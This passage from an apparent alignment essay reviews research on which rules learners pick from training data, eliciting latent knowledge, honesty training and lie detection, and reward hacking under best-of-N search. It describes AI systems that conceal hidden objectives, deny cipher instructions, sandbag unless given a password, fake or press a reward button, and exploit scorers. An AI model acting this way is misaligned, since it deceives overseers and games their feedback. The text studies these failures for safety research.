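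Each later stage starts from the final values of the previous one. Suppose red, diamond and cross are equally strong and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red crosses only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, a red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only another 0.5 and divides it between red and cross. The diamond's value doesn't change because the second stage includes no diamonds. The agent ends up valuing diamonds twice as much as crosses, although it trained on crosses last. The real agents showed both effects. For example, one that trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds.

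The full method also allows training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another. It uses 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents, to describe networks with 4.8 million parameters each. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases that weren't near-ties, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage of training. Ignoring the order of the stages lowered accuracy only to 87.1%, so order had a real but small effect overall. These accuracies were measured on the data used for fitting, but the method's average error was almost the same on held-out training histories. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of two-stage agents much better than chance.

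This is good evidence that a learner's preferences among fitting rules can be predicted, at least for one type of network in one type of maze. However, the researchers trained each agent with only one random seed, and they knew in advance which features to measure. Nobody has a complete list of a burrito's features, let alone their strengths. The network's preferences also had little to do with what anyone wanted it to learn. A teacher who used red diamonds to teach "diamond" would mostly have taught "red", and would have needed to know the strengths of the features for this network to predict that.

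### Taking a shortcut with the right rule available

A network might learn the wrong rule because it can't represent the right one. Yang and colleagues designed an experiment to separate this explanation from a preference for the wrong rule. They trained small Transformers from scratch to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit at each step. For example, add(square(double(2)), 1) becomes 4, then 6, then 7. A chain-of-thought model wrote out its steps in one long text and could read all of it. A recursive model started a new context for each subproblem and passed only the answer back, so it could never read anything outside the current subproblem. Both used the same six-layer network.

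The intended rule uses only the current subproblem. Yang and colleagues proved that, in an idealised Transformer, a chain-of-thought model can also follow this rule by identifying the relevant part of the text and ignoring the rest. This requires only a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. With enough training data, both models became nearly perfect on new expressions from the same source.

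The researchers then planted a signal elsewhere in the text that always agreed with the right answer during training. In one version, a value from deep in the working equalled the final answer, so the model could copy it. In another, whether the answer's position in the text was odd or even revealed the answer. They then tested the model on the same task, but without the agreement between the signal and the answer.

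| Planted signal | Chain-of-thought accuracy | Chain-of-thought answers that followed the signal | Recursive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value returned from deep in the working | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Hidden intermediate value | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Combination of distant values | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Combination of values near the answer | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Combination weighted by position | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
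| Odd or even position of the answer | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

While the planted signal still agreed with the intended rule, the chain-of-thought model scored at least 99.7% in every version. After the researchers broke that agreement, most of its errors were the answers the signal predicted, so it had learned the shortcut rather than just being confused by unfamiliar text. The proof allows the chain-of-thought model a somewhat larger network than the experiment used, so it doesn't strictly show that these six layers could implement the intended rule. But it makes lack of capacity an unlikely explanation for the errors.

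A theorem in the same paper shows that a short enough shortcut must fail on a familiar subproblem. If the chain-of-thought model has learned a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem, then there is at least one training subproblem that it answers correctly inside a longer text but wrongly by itself. Otherwise, the learned rule would fit the data using only the current subproblem, and so could not be shorter than every rule that does.

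A similar weakness appeared on longer problems, even without a planted signal. Both models were at least 99.6% accurate on texts up to the maximum training length. On texts 1.25 to 1.5 times that length, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell to 24.5%, while the recursive model's stayed at 99.3%. The recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4% on texts more than five times the training length.

These results support Christiano's doubts about relying on intended generalisation, because making the right rule available didn't lead the network to learn it. They also suggest hiding whatever the intended rule doesn't use, since a classifier that never receives the foil can't rely on it. But the designers have to know what to hide, so this doesn't help a teacher who never thinks of foil. These networks had no pretraining, so the experiment doesn't test the optimists' hope that reading human text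 makes a model's preferences among rules more like a human's.

### People and language models learning the same rules

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested that hope with a task that psychologists had already given to people. A participant sees a few objects at a time, such as a large blue circle, and guesses which of them are "wudsy". The participant then learns the right answers and moves on to the next set. The task had 112 rules, with about 75 objects for each. Thirty-four rules combined an object's own properties, as in "blue or small", and the other 78 also involved comparisons with the other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object". About 22 people had worked on each list of objects. The language models received the same lists in words.

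| Accuracy on the last quarter of objects | People | GPT-4 | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about an object's own properties | 93.2% | 98.7% | 96.9% |
| Rules that compare objects | 79.2% | 73.7% | 78.4% |
| All rules | 83.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

These models are several generations old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what current ones can do. But their results show that a model trained mainly to predict text can learn new rules from a few dozen examples about as well as people can.

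Models with similar accuracy may have learned different rules. Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using. For rules about an object's own properties, its statements agreed with 96.3% of its own labels, but its final statement was equivalent to the true rule in only 44.1% of cases. For rules that compared objects, its final statement was equivalent in none of the 78 cases. A statistical program with logical operations built in found an equivalent rule in 82.4% and 22.7% of cases, respectively. GPT-4 tended to string together descriptions of the positive examples. When the true rule was "circle and blue", it gave "large and blue", which fitted 85% of the known labels.

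Some of GPT-4's successes also depended on the narrow range of objects. When the rule was "not a circle", GPT-4 answered "triangle or rectangle". Loo and colleagues counted this as correct because every object in the task was a circle, a triangle or a rectangle. A star would fit the first rule but not the second. We can't tell which rule people had in mind, because the original researchers found that participants' descriptions were much vaguer than the rules they seemed to be using. Loo and colleagues suggest that people, like GPT-4, may build up long descriptions instead of looking for the shortest rule.

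To compare how Gemma and people learn over time, researchers adjusted about 2% of the model's parameters so that its answers matched people's, then tested it on new lists of objects. Its probabilities accounted for 84.8% of the variation in human answers, including many of the drops in accuracy after a surprising example. A version trained on the correct labels instead was more accurate, at 92.7%, but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation, so getting the rules right was not enough to make it learn as people do.

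When Loo and colleagues left 20 of the 112 rules out of this training, the model still predicted people's answers to those 20 about as well as if it had trained on them. Many of the 20 were new combinations of familiar parts, such as "circle" and "blue". But the training barely changed the model's answers on two rules of a new kind, about whether an object's shape had the majority or the minority colour. After training on the minority rule, the model explained only 22% of the variation in people's answers on the majority rule, up from 0.

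The result on new combinations is encouraging for the optimists, because "a burrito that is safe to eat" also combines concepts that a language model already has. But Gemma resembled people this closely only after training on human answers, and the resemblance was much weaker for a concept that the training did not cover.

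## Learning to predict the labeller instead of the thing labelled

Loo and colleagues trained Gemma on people's answers because they wanted a model of how people learn. A teacher who wants a system to learn which burritos are safe to eat may accidentally train it to predict the teacher's judgments instead. The rule "the teacher would call it safe to eat" fits every label the teacher will ever give, including the mistakes, so more labels from the teacher can't rule it out. Predicting a judge is the right goal for someone who defines a burrito as whatever the judge approves, but not for someone who wants the food itself to be safe.

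### From the strawberry to the button

On his page about sensory data, Yudkowsky describes a small version of the problem of teaching a system about objects instead of camera images. The task is to build a program that has a causal model of its surroundings, can learn concepts at any level of that model (including raw images), and can fake its own camera input. The program succeeds if it learns a goal from examples and then pursues the real object, even when it could fake the image. The robot that only seemed to put its block in the slot would have failed this test.

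A program that passed this test could still learn the wrong concept, because the labels have causes too. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), Yudkowsky imagines two people teaching a system to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. User1 chooses objects and places them on the pedestal. User2 watches and presses a button when an object there looks like a strawberry. Each label results from a chain of events: a farm grows a strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, and User2 sees it, decides that it is a strawberry, and presses the button. The teachers want the system to learn the concept of a strawberry, but it could learn a concept about any other link in the chain, such as "things from strawberry farms" or "things that make User2 think of strawberries".

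In the chain from strawberry to belief to button press, the concepts near the end fit the labels best. Suppose there are 1,000 training labels. In 15 cases, User1 put out a plastic strawberry that fooled User2. In five more, User2 slipped on a banana peel and hit the button while a scarf was on the pedestal. A rule about strawberries matches 980 of the labels, a rule about what User2 believes matches 995, and a rule about what gets the button pressed matches all 1,000. The button rule can use everything the strawberry rule uses, since strawberries usually lead to presses, and can also account for banana peels, which the strawberry rule can't. So if a learner understands the whole chain and training rewards only accuracy, it will learn the button rule.

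A less capable learner that understands fruit but not psychology cannot form the rule about User2's beliefs, so "strawberry" may be the best rule it can find. Yudkowsky warned that the system could first learn the better-fitting rule when it passes some threshold of intelligence, after the designers have tested the earlier version and found nothing wrong.

Asking the user also becomes harder. A system that is unsure whether fakes count might make a convincing plastic strawberry and put it on the pedestal. User2 presses the button, and the system concludes that fakes count. If it is unsure whether only the button matters, it can press the button itself and again get a positive label. Such experiments always favour the concept further along the chain, so the system would have to describe the rival concepts to the user in words, or show the user the hypothetical case in enough detail to reveal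 the fake. Having a third person overrule User2 only adds another link to the chain, because the system can learn to predict or manipulate that person as well.

Yudkowsky also considered forbidding the system to explain the labels through its model of User2. But a sufficiently complicated description of the object's surface can amount to a description of what fools User2, so the system could still learn the forbidden rule in that form. He thought designers might be able to prevent this by forcing everything the system learns about User2 into one part of its model, or by forbidding the strawberry concept to grow more complex once it works well. He suggested testing such ideas on an artificial User2 that makes regular mistakes. Some of those mistakes, and some ways of reaching the button, would appear only after training, to imitate a system that is gaining new abilities.

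### Honest answers and answers that score well

Christiano took up the same problem for systems that answer questions. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagines training a system both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. The designers train it on questions people can answer reliably and hope it will then report whatever it knows. For example, if it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when someone asks.

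In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Christiano distinguishes two policies a system might learn. Under the intended policy, which the designers want, the system answers honestly by translating what its model of the world contains into words. Under the instrumental policy, it gives whatever answer will score well in training. If the score depends on matching human answers, that means predicting what a person would say. Both policies do well on questions that people can answer, but their answers differ on the rest. Christiano gives the example of a system that watches several days of video and predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. The system reports the blackmail under the intended policy, but conceals it under the instrumental policy if the people who write the training answers would have missed it.

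Christiano gave two reasons why training may favour the instrumental policy. The first is that it can reuse the system's existing model of people, which a system needs to predict the world well and which includes how people use language. The instrumental policy only has to locate the part of that model that determines which answer goes into the training set, whereas the intended policy needs its own rules for connecting the system's model of the world with words. His illustrative figures are 1,000 bits to specify the instrumental policy and 10,000 for the intended one. If a learner halves a rule's probability for each extra bit, the instrumental policy is 2^9,000 times as probable before training.

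The other reason, which also worried Wentworth, is that people make predictable mistakes, and these lower only the honest policy's accuracy. Suppose Christiano's figures were reversed, so that the honest policy started with a 9,000-bit advantage. If each predictable mistake reduced that advantage by five bits, it would be gone after 1,800 mistakes. Christiano concluded that designers who keep collecting such data, and do nothing clever about the mistakes, will eventually get the instrumental policy however good the learner's biases are.

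His remedy for the reuse problem was to have the honest policy save at least as much description as it adds. The learner settles on two ways of answering, one honest and one instrumental, before it has filled in how people behave. It then fills in the rest of its model, keeping only versions in which the two agree on a set of reliable questions. Very few conceivable models of people would use language correctly on all of those questions. If the share is 2^(−10,000), requiring agreement narrows down the model of people as much as 10,000 bits of description would, which makes up for the description the honest rules add.

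At best, this brings the two policies level. To break the tie, Christiano proposed adding a more careful labelling process, with extra camera footage, many witnesses and help from AI systems. The designers would use it to find questions that the simple process gets wrong, and add those to the training data with the correct answers. "Predict the simple labeller" then no longer fits the data. "Predict the careful labeller" still does, but Christiano hoped that it would take more bits to describe (he put it at 2,000), because it is hard for a system to simulate helpers as large as itself.

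| Answer the system gives | Second answer, which must agree on reliable questions | Bits to describe both | Bits saved by agreement | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Simple labeller's | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest | Careful labeller's | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Careful labeller's | Careful labeller's | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Careful labeller's | Simple labeller's | at least 2,000 | under 1,000 (assumed) | over 1,000 |

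The simplest combination gives honest answers, but only under assumptions that Christiano called "somewhat-heroic", and he thought the details were fairly unlikely to hold up. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a researcher who worked with him on the scheme identified many problems with it and found patches for some. Christiano didn't think his scheme had succeeded, but he was reasonably optimistic that some approach could deal with both predictable mistakes and the reuse of a model of people. He also knew of many other ways in which training on checkable questions could fail.

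The system may also divide up the world differently from people, which makes it harder to define an honest answer. In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, Christiano describes an idealised person who works out how probable each state of the world is and then reads off the answer to a question such as "Is there a cat in the room?" This works because the question has a simple meaning in the person's own model. A system whose model lacks those states needs a translation. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* considers a hard case where the simplest way for the system to answer is to translate its model into the human's model first. If the human's model can't represent an odourless toxin, an answer produced this way will leave the toxin out.

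### A theorem about feedback

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the general problem its usual name, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in a report later in 2021. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues stated the problem formally and proved a limit on solving it. Their main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather, including some about sunshine, which no instrument measured.

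A variable is observable for someone who has direct access to it when making a decision, and latent for them otherwise. Temperature is observable for both the weather reporter and its developers, and sunshine is latent for both, though the reporter may be better at guessing it. A drone and its owner may receive the same laser scans, but only the drone can work out the shapes of nearby objects from them. Developers want to elicit the AI's knowledge of variables that are latent for the developers, whether or not they are also latent for the AI.

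Friedl and colleagues define an agent as something that returns a policy for every way its environment might change. The agent is robustly capable if each of those policies gets the highest possible expected score. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero, and the score depends on the actual wind. A robustly capable reporter that learns of the fault stops repeating "no wind" and estimates the wind from the other measurements. An answer is honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who calls a player offside because he trusts a mistaken linesman is honest, even though the call is wrong.

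A training strategy consists of a score, a way of choosing training data, and an algorithm that turns the initial agent into a trained one. The score can depend only on variables the developers observe. For questions about sunshine, it can therefore depend only on what an evaluator believes, not on whether the sun shone.

In the paper's example, temperatures in training average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C, and temperatures in a hotter country average 20°C with a standard deviation of 4°C. Suppose the evaluators call a day sunny whenever it is above 15°C, and this is right for every day in training. About 16% of those days are above 15°C. An agent that reports sunshine and one that reports the evaluators' opinion give identical answers in training, and both get full marks. In the hotter country, about 89% of days are above 15°C. If the evaluators keep their rule, the agent that reports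 their opinion will call 89% of days sunny, however many are overcast.

The proof has the same structure:

1. During training the evaluator is always right, so the goals "give the true answer" and "give the evaluator's answer" have exactly the same best policies.
2. Under some change that training did not include, the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent could foresee, so the two goals call for different answers.
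3. Take an agent that is perfect at giving the evaluator's answer under every possible change. By step 1, it is also perfect at giving the true answer during training.
4. Suppose the training strategy is indifferent among robustly capable agents, which means that, for all the developers know, it could return any of them. Then it could return this one.

Friedl and colleagues conclude that no strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. The argument identifies one bad agent that training could return, but not how likely that outcome is. It also depends heavily on the indifference in step 4. Training real learners tends to produce some rules rather than others that fit equally well, as it did with the maze agents. If a network's biases favoured honest answers, and the developers had good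 grounds for knowing this, the theorem would not apply. It therefore doesn't rule out the optimists' main hope, but it shows that perfect feedback can't replace that hope. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use a model's internal workings, since two agents with the same behaviour may differ inside. Friedl and colleagues recommend research on feedback that uses those workings.

They also proved a stronger result for evaluators whose training feedback contains learnable mistakes, meaning cases where the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the rainfall on a warm day implies a 30% chance of sunshine, but the agent is 95% sure that the evaluators will say "sunny". Answering "sunny" scores 0.95 points on average and "not sunny" scores 0.05, so every agent that gets the best possible score will answer dishonestly. Occasional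 random slips don't have this effect, because the agent can't predict them. An agent counts as honest only if all its answers are honest, so a single learnable mistake by the evaluators is enough to disqualify every agent that gets the best possible score.

Both theorems assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so neither theorem covers the case where their world models differ. If the system has no concept that corresponds to "sunshine", it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.

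### Whether honesty carries over to questions people can't check

The theorem doesn't establish how real learners choose between the two policies, so experiments have to settle it. Christiano proposed one in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). It starts with a model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French text. Trainers who speak only English teach it to answer questions about French grammar and the meanings of words, using a textbook and a dictionary to check its answers. They can't check answers about tone, such as whether a speaker is angry or sad. The model has presumably learned something about tone, because tone helps predict the next word. After training, bilingual speakers check whether its answers about tone reflect what it has learned.

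Christiano expected this plain version to fail, so he suggested also training the model to give plausible answers about tone. If someone asks whether the author is angry or sad, an English speaker can reject the reply "*en colère* means 'angry'" without knowing any French. Training would then leave only models that tell the truth about tone and models that make up convincing answers. Since the model has to be accurate about grammar and vocabulary anyway, honesty about everything might be easiest for it to learn. He wanted three to five categories of question instead of thousands because he expected the real problem to involve only a few large jumps, such as from questions that people can answer with careful thought to questions they never get right.

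Christiano gave a strong positive result a chance of about 50%. A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* gave a negative result more than 80%, depending on what counted as negative. Christiano's main worry about his design was that the internet is full of people honestly explaining French, so a model may have learned to do this before the experiment. A model that plays StarCraft but has never read about it would be a better subject. He also didn't expect models like GPT-3 to adopt the instrumental policy, so a failure would probably have a more ordinary cause.

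Later experiments show that a small amount of honesty training can carry over to very different tasks. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it told the truth when the user asked whether its answer had been correct. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models long tasks with a secret instruction, such as to book only American Airlines flights however expensive they were, and told them to keep it confidential. When asked whether it had a hidden objective, the original model never admitted to one. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had none. The F1 score, which is 1 when a model admits to every hidden objective and never confesses falsely, rose from 0 to 0.98.

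The result is encouraging because the test questions were very different from the training questions. But the secret was a sentence in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat it, whereas Christiano's question concerns things a model has worked out about the world that no person has put into words. The confessions were also less complete than you'd expect from the F1 score. Further questioning brought out 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. Asking the model whether it had done anything harmful worked less well than asking directly about hidden objectives, partly because some of the objectives weren't obviously harmful.

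*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein et al., 2025) found a smaller effect across a wider range of lies. It used five settings in which Claude models gave answers that they apparently had the knowledge to recognise as false. In one, the researchers had trained a model to obey instructions in a simple cipher and to deny that it could see any. An overseer who can't read the cipher can't tell that the denial is false, which is close to the situation ELK is about. Without using labelled examples from any of the five settings, the researchers raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52% by training on unrelated examples of honesty, and to 65% by also adding a prompt that encouraged honesty.

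They also tried to detect the lies. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement, so guessing scores 0.5. Asking the model whether its own statement was true scored 0.82, and asking a version trained to be honest scored 0.88. Some of the false statements may not have been lies. In one setting, a model solved mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contained a password. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation, it described 77% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but also 40% of its correct ones.

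Honesty training still uses human examples, but another approach removes the labeller, so the system has nobody to predict. The algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model label a set of examples itself, looking for labels that are consistent and help to predict one another. On a task where pretrained models do much better than people, five annotators labelled 100 test examples and were right 60% of the time. The algorithm reached 80%, as high as the model reached with correct labels, while prompting the model with the annotators' labels did clearly worse. But the approach finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which poems were better, it had no way to discover that preference without labels.

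People's opinions remain in the data even when the labels are removed. One unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search, searches a model's internals for a feature that gives confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Truth has this property, since exactly one of "this burrito is safe" and "this burrito is not safe" is true. Alice's belief about the burrito has it too, if she has made up her mind. The method therefore can't distinguish truth from Alice's belief by consistency alone, and it tends to return whichever is more prominent.

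Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of unsupervised elicitation methods for this weakness. They gave a Llama 3.1 model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one at random. In some runs, a character in the prompt agreed with that solution; in others, the solution had extra punctuation or an unusual tense. Accuracy fell most when the distraction was the character's opinion. When the task was to identify which claims by politicians were factually correct, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning instead.

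The same study tested easy-to-hard generalisation, the closest of these methods to Christiano's original strategy of training on questions designers can check and hoping for honest answers to harder ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to the harder tasks. This method was also unreliable. No method was reliable when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as when 99% of a set of computer commands are harmless and the task is to find the malicious ones, or when the data included political value judgements that have no correct answer. Combining easy labelled questions with the unsupervised methods, so that the labels might rule out concepts like a character's opinion, recovered only part of the lost performance.

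## What changes when a system searches for instances

The tests of honesty and elicitation used examples supplied by researchers. A task-directed AI has a harder job because it generates the examples itself. To carry out the order "make a burrito", it considers many possible burritos and makes the one that its learned rule scores highest. A classifier that is wrong about one object in a million can still be excellent, because that object will hardly ever come up. But if the rule gives that object its top score, a system that searches enough possibilities will find it and make it.

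Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that a learner searching for high reward has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function". It looks for anything that earns a high reward, whether or not the designers intended it, and an ordinary reward function can't respond. They list six sources of this problem, one of which is rewards that depend on learned concepts. A neural network takes in many inputs, and a search can exploit it if its scores are far too high along just one direction in the space of those inputs.

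### One impostor in a million

Suppose that one candidate in a million is an impostor, meaning something that isn't a real burrito but outscores every real one. A system that considers N candidates and makes the highest-scoring one will make an impostor whenever the N candidates include one. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^N

| Candidates considered | Chance of an impostor if the system makes the best | If it picks at random from the top 1% | If it picks at random from all accepted candidates |
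|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0002% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0002% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 0.0002% |
| 10,000,000 | more than 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.0002% |

Every row uses the same rule, and only the amount of searching differs. The same problem arises in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and a scorer picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a larger N makes a strong answer more likely, but may also make it easier to find answers that exploit the scorer's errors.

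The calculation assumes that the system draws its candidates independently from a source where the rate of impostors stays at one in a million. If all ten million candidates are small variations on one recipe, they may not include an impostor. A planner that repeatedly changes a candidate to raise its score could find one much sooner. Suppose 30 yes-or-no choices define a burrito, and each affects the score independently of the others. There are 2^30, or about a billion, possible burritos, but the system can find the highest-scoring one with 30 comparisons by settling one choice at a time.

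The last column assumes the rule accepts half of all candidates. An accepted candidate picked at random then has a two in a million chance of being an impostor, no matter how many candidates the system considered. Picking from the top 1% is a compromise that still favours high scores. It makes no candidate more than 100 times as probable as before, a limit of 6.6 bits in Taylor's measure of unnaturalness.

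Picking a typical case offers less protection when real successes are rare. If a million candidates include about ten real successes and one impostor, a random choice among those eleven is an impostor 9% of the time. This seriously limits the method for hard tasks such as curing a disease, where almost every plan fails.

Amodei and colleagues suggested a similar approach, capping the reward. If every score above the cap counts the same, a non-burrito with an extreme score only ties with ordinary burritos. They pointed out that a cap doesn't help when cheating is easy, since a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can get the full reward by closing its eyes.

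### Past the edge of the examples

A rule that separates two groups of examples often gives higher scores to things further from the boundary than any example, so an impostor can outscore every real burrito. Suppose the stale burritos in Yudkowsky's example have a freshness of −1 and the fresh ones +1, and training produces the rule score = 3 × freshness. With the same conversion as in the toxin classifier, a fresh burrito gets a 95% probability of being a burrito. An object with a freshness of 2 gets 99.8%, and one with a freshness of 3 gets 99.99%.

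No real burrito has a freshness above 1, but the examples don't teach the network that 1 is the maximum. An object with a freshness of 3 could look very different depending on what the network actually measures. If it detects staleness by how dry the tortilla is, the "freshest" burrito it can make is soaking wet.

An early proposal for aligning AI was to train a system on smiling faces, as examples of outcomes it should bring about. Arbital considers a generous version in which the system learns about faces in the world and not just pictures of them. The simplest rule that fits the examples might still describe only the shape of a smile. A system that tried to satisfy this rule as much as possible might turn all the matter within reach into molecular smiley faces, because it could make far more of those than of smiling people. If a head is 20 centimetres across and a molecular smiley is 20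 nanometres across, about 10^21 smileys would take up the same volume as one head.

Asking for a single smile would remove the system's reason to make so many, but it would still have reason to make a molecular one if that kind takes fewer resources or scores higher. Arbital suggests that a conservative concept might accept only smiles on human heads experiencing pleasure, though a system that also planned conservatively might then produce those smiles with existing drugs such as heroin.

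Chelsea Finn's robot did something similar on a small scale when it put its block in a position where the block only looked as if it was in the slot. The recogniser may have been right about every demonstration, because in the demonstrations a block that looked in place was in place. Once the robot could choose where to put the block, it could find positions where the block looked in place but wasn't.

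The team apparently added joint positions, which would have fixed this. An arm that reaches the slot has different joint angles from one that stops short, so the recogniser could tell the two cases apart even when the images matched. The team could make this repair because they had seen the failure and knew which measurement was missing.

### The most likely burrito and the most burrito-like one

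Christiano proposed avoiding the extreme burrito by having the system make the thing most likely to be a burrito, given its uncertainty about what the word means. Yudkowsky doubted that this would reliably differ from making the most burrito-like thing.

If the system considers only one rule, there is no difference. The probability rises with the score, so the soaking wet burrito is both the most burrito-like and the most likely to be a burrito. The two can differ only if the system considers several rules. Suppose it also considers a rule that agrees about ordinary burritos but rejects anything with a freshness above 1, and gives this rule a probability w. An ordinary fresh burrito gets 95% under both rules. The wet one gets 99.99% under the original rule and 0% under the new one, so its overall probability is

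99.99% × (1 − w)

The wet burrito's overall probability falls below 95% only if w is more than about 5%. If w is 1%, the probability is 99% and the system still makes the wet burrito. Uncertainty therefore helps only if the system assigns enough probability to the right alternative.

The system could instead make only burritos that do well under every plausible rule. It would then avoid the wet burrito even if the stricter rule had only a 1% chance of being correct. But this works only if the candidates include a stricter rule, and if the list is long enough, at least one rule may exclude every burrito the system can make.

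Yudkowsky also suggested that the system might learn to model how people classify burritos. It could then present a weird object whose appearance makes people suddenly certain that it is a burrito. Seeking the most likely burrito would not prevent this, because the system has learned to predict the labeller, and this object is the one most likely to be labelled a burrito. Christiano agreed that his approach depends on a good distribution over what "burrito" means, but thought Yudkowsky's approach needed one too.

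### When more searching helps

Searching with an imperfect scorer isn't always harmful. It depends on which candidates the scorer's errors favour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same amount to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the candidates perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring one causes no systematic harm.

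Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n scores from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The mean matters most when n is small, and the spread matters most when n is large. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers are more spread out, more searching helps at first and then does harm. The two highest scores meet at about

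n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the scores of right answers have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, n* is about 90. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, n* is about 66 million. A small difference in the scorer can therefore greatly change how much searching is safe.

This formula leaves out how common right and wrong answers are. Yano and colleagues give a version that includes this. If only one answer in a million is wrong, their version moves the first crossing from 90 to roughly 700 billion. The impostor calculation gave a much worse result because it assumed that impostors outscore everything else. At the other extreme, if the scores of right and wrong answers have the same spread and right answers score higher on average, accuracy approaches 100% as the search grows.

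Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with a cleaning robot whose use of bleach normally reflects how much it cleans. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

Maier and colleagues rely on mathematical work that compares how often extreme scoring errors and extreme true quality occur. If extreme errors are common enough by comparison, choosing ever higher scores lowers true quality, in some cases without limit. They argue that because nobody can write down the true goal exactly, nobody can measure these errors well enough to predict when true quality will start to fall. They therefore want a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI. The proofs cover particular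 families of distributions, and the claim that the harmful case is a plausible default for such systems rests on argument rather than measurement.

### What happens with real scorers

People can't judge millions of answers, so most experiments treat a large model's scores as the truth. Researchers train a smaller scorer on the large model's preferences, search for answers that the smaller scorer rates highly, and then score those answers with the large model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in an influential 2023 study. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the large model's score at first rose with the square root of the amount of optimisation, then stalled or fell.

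That study measured optimisation by how far the chosen answers depart from the model's usual ones. For best-of-N sampling, this is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.6 for a hundred candidates and 15.1 for ten million. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Dubois and colleagues found in 2023 that quality fell once N passed 16 if 25% of the labels were noisy, which is about the rate at which real annotators disagree.

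*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. True quality fell more when the scorer had learned from noisy labels or less data, though it sometimes fell without noise. In some cases, it fell from the start. A softer selection method, which doesn't always take the top answer, could reach the same peak and then stay almost level. This supports choosing less extreme candidates, but the designers had to choose a suitable degree of softness.

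Yano and colleagues avoided a stand-in for the truth by using mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. They had 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. With a scorer of 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Answers to choose from | Accuracy on all problems | Accuracy on problems where searching did harm |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| 1,024 | 37.9% | 15.3% |
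| 8,192 | 39.5% | 4.9% |

More searching improved results overall, which supports people who are less worried about learned scorers. Results still collapsed on some problems, but the researchers selected these because searching did harm, so they don't show how common the collapse is. Right answers usually had higher average scores. But for five of the six scorers, wrong answers had a wider spread of scores on all three datasets the researchers compared, which is the condition under which more searching eventually does harm.

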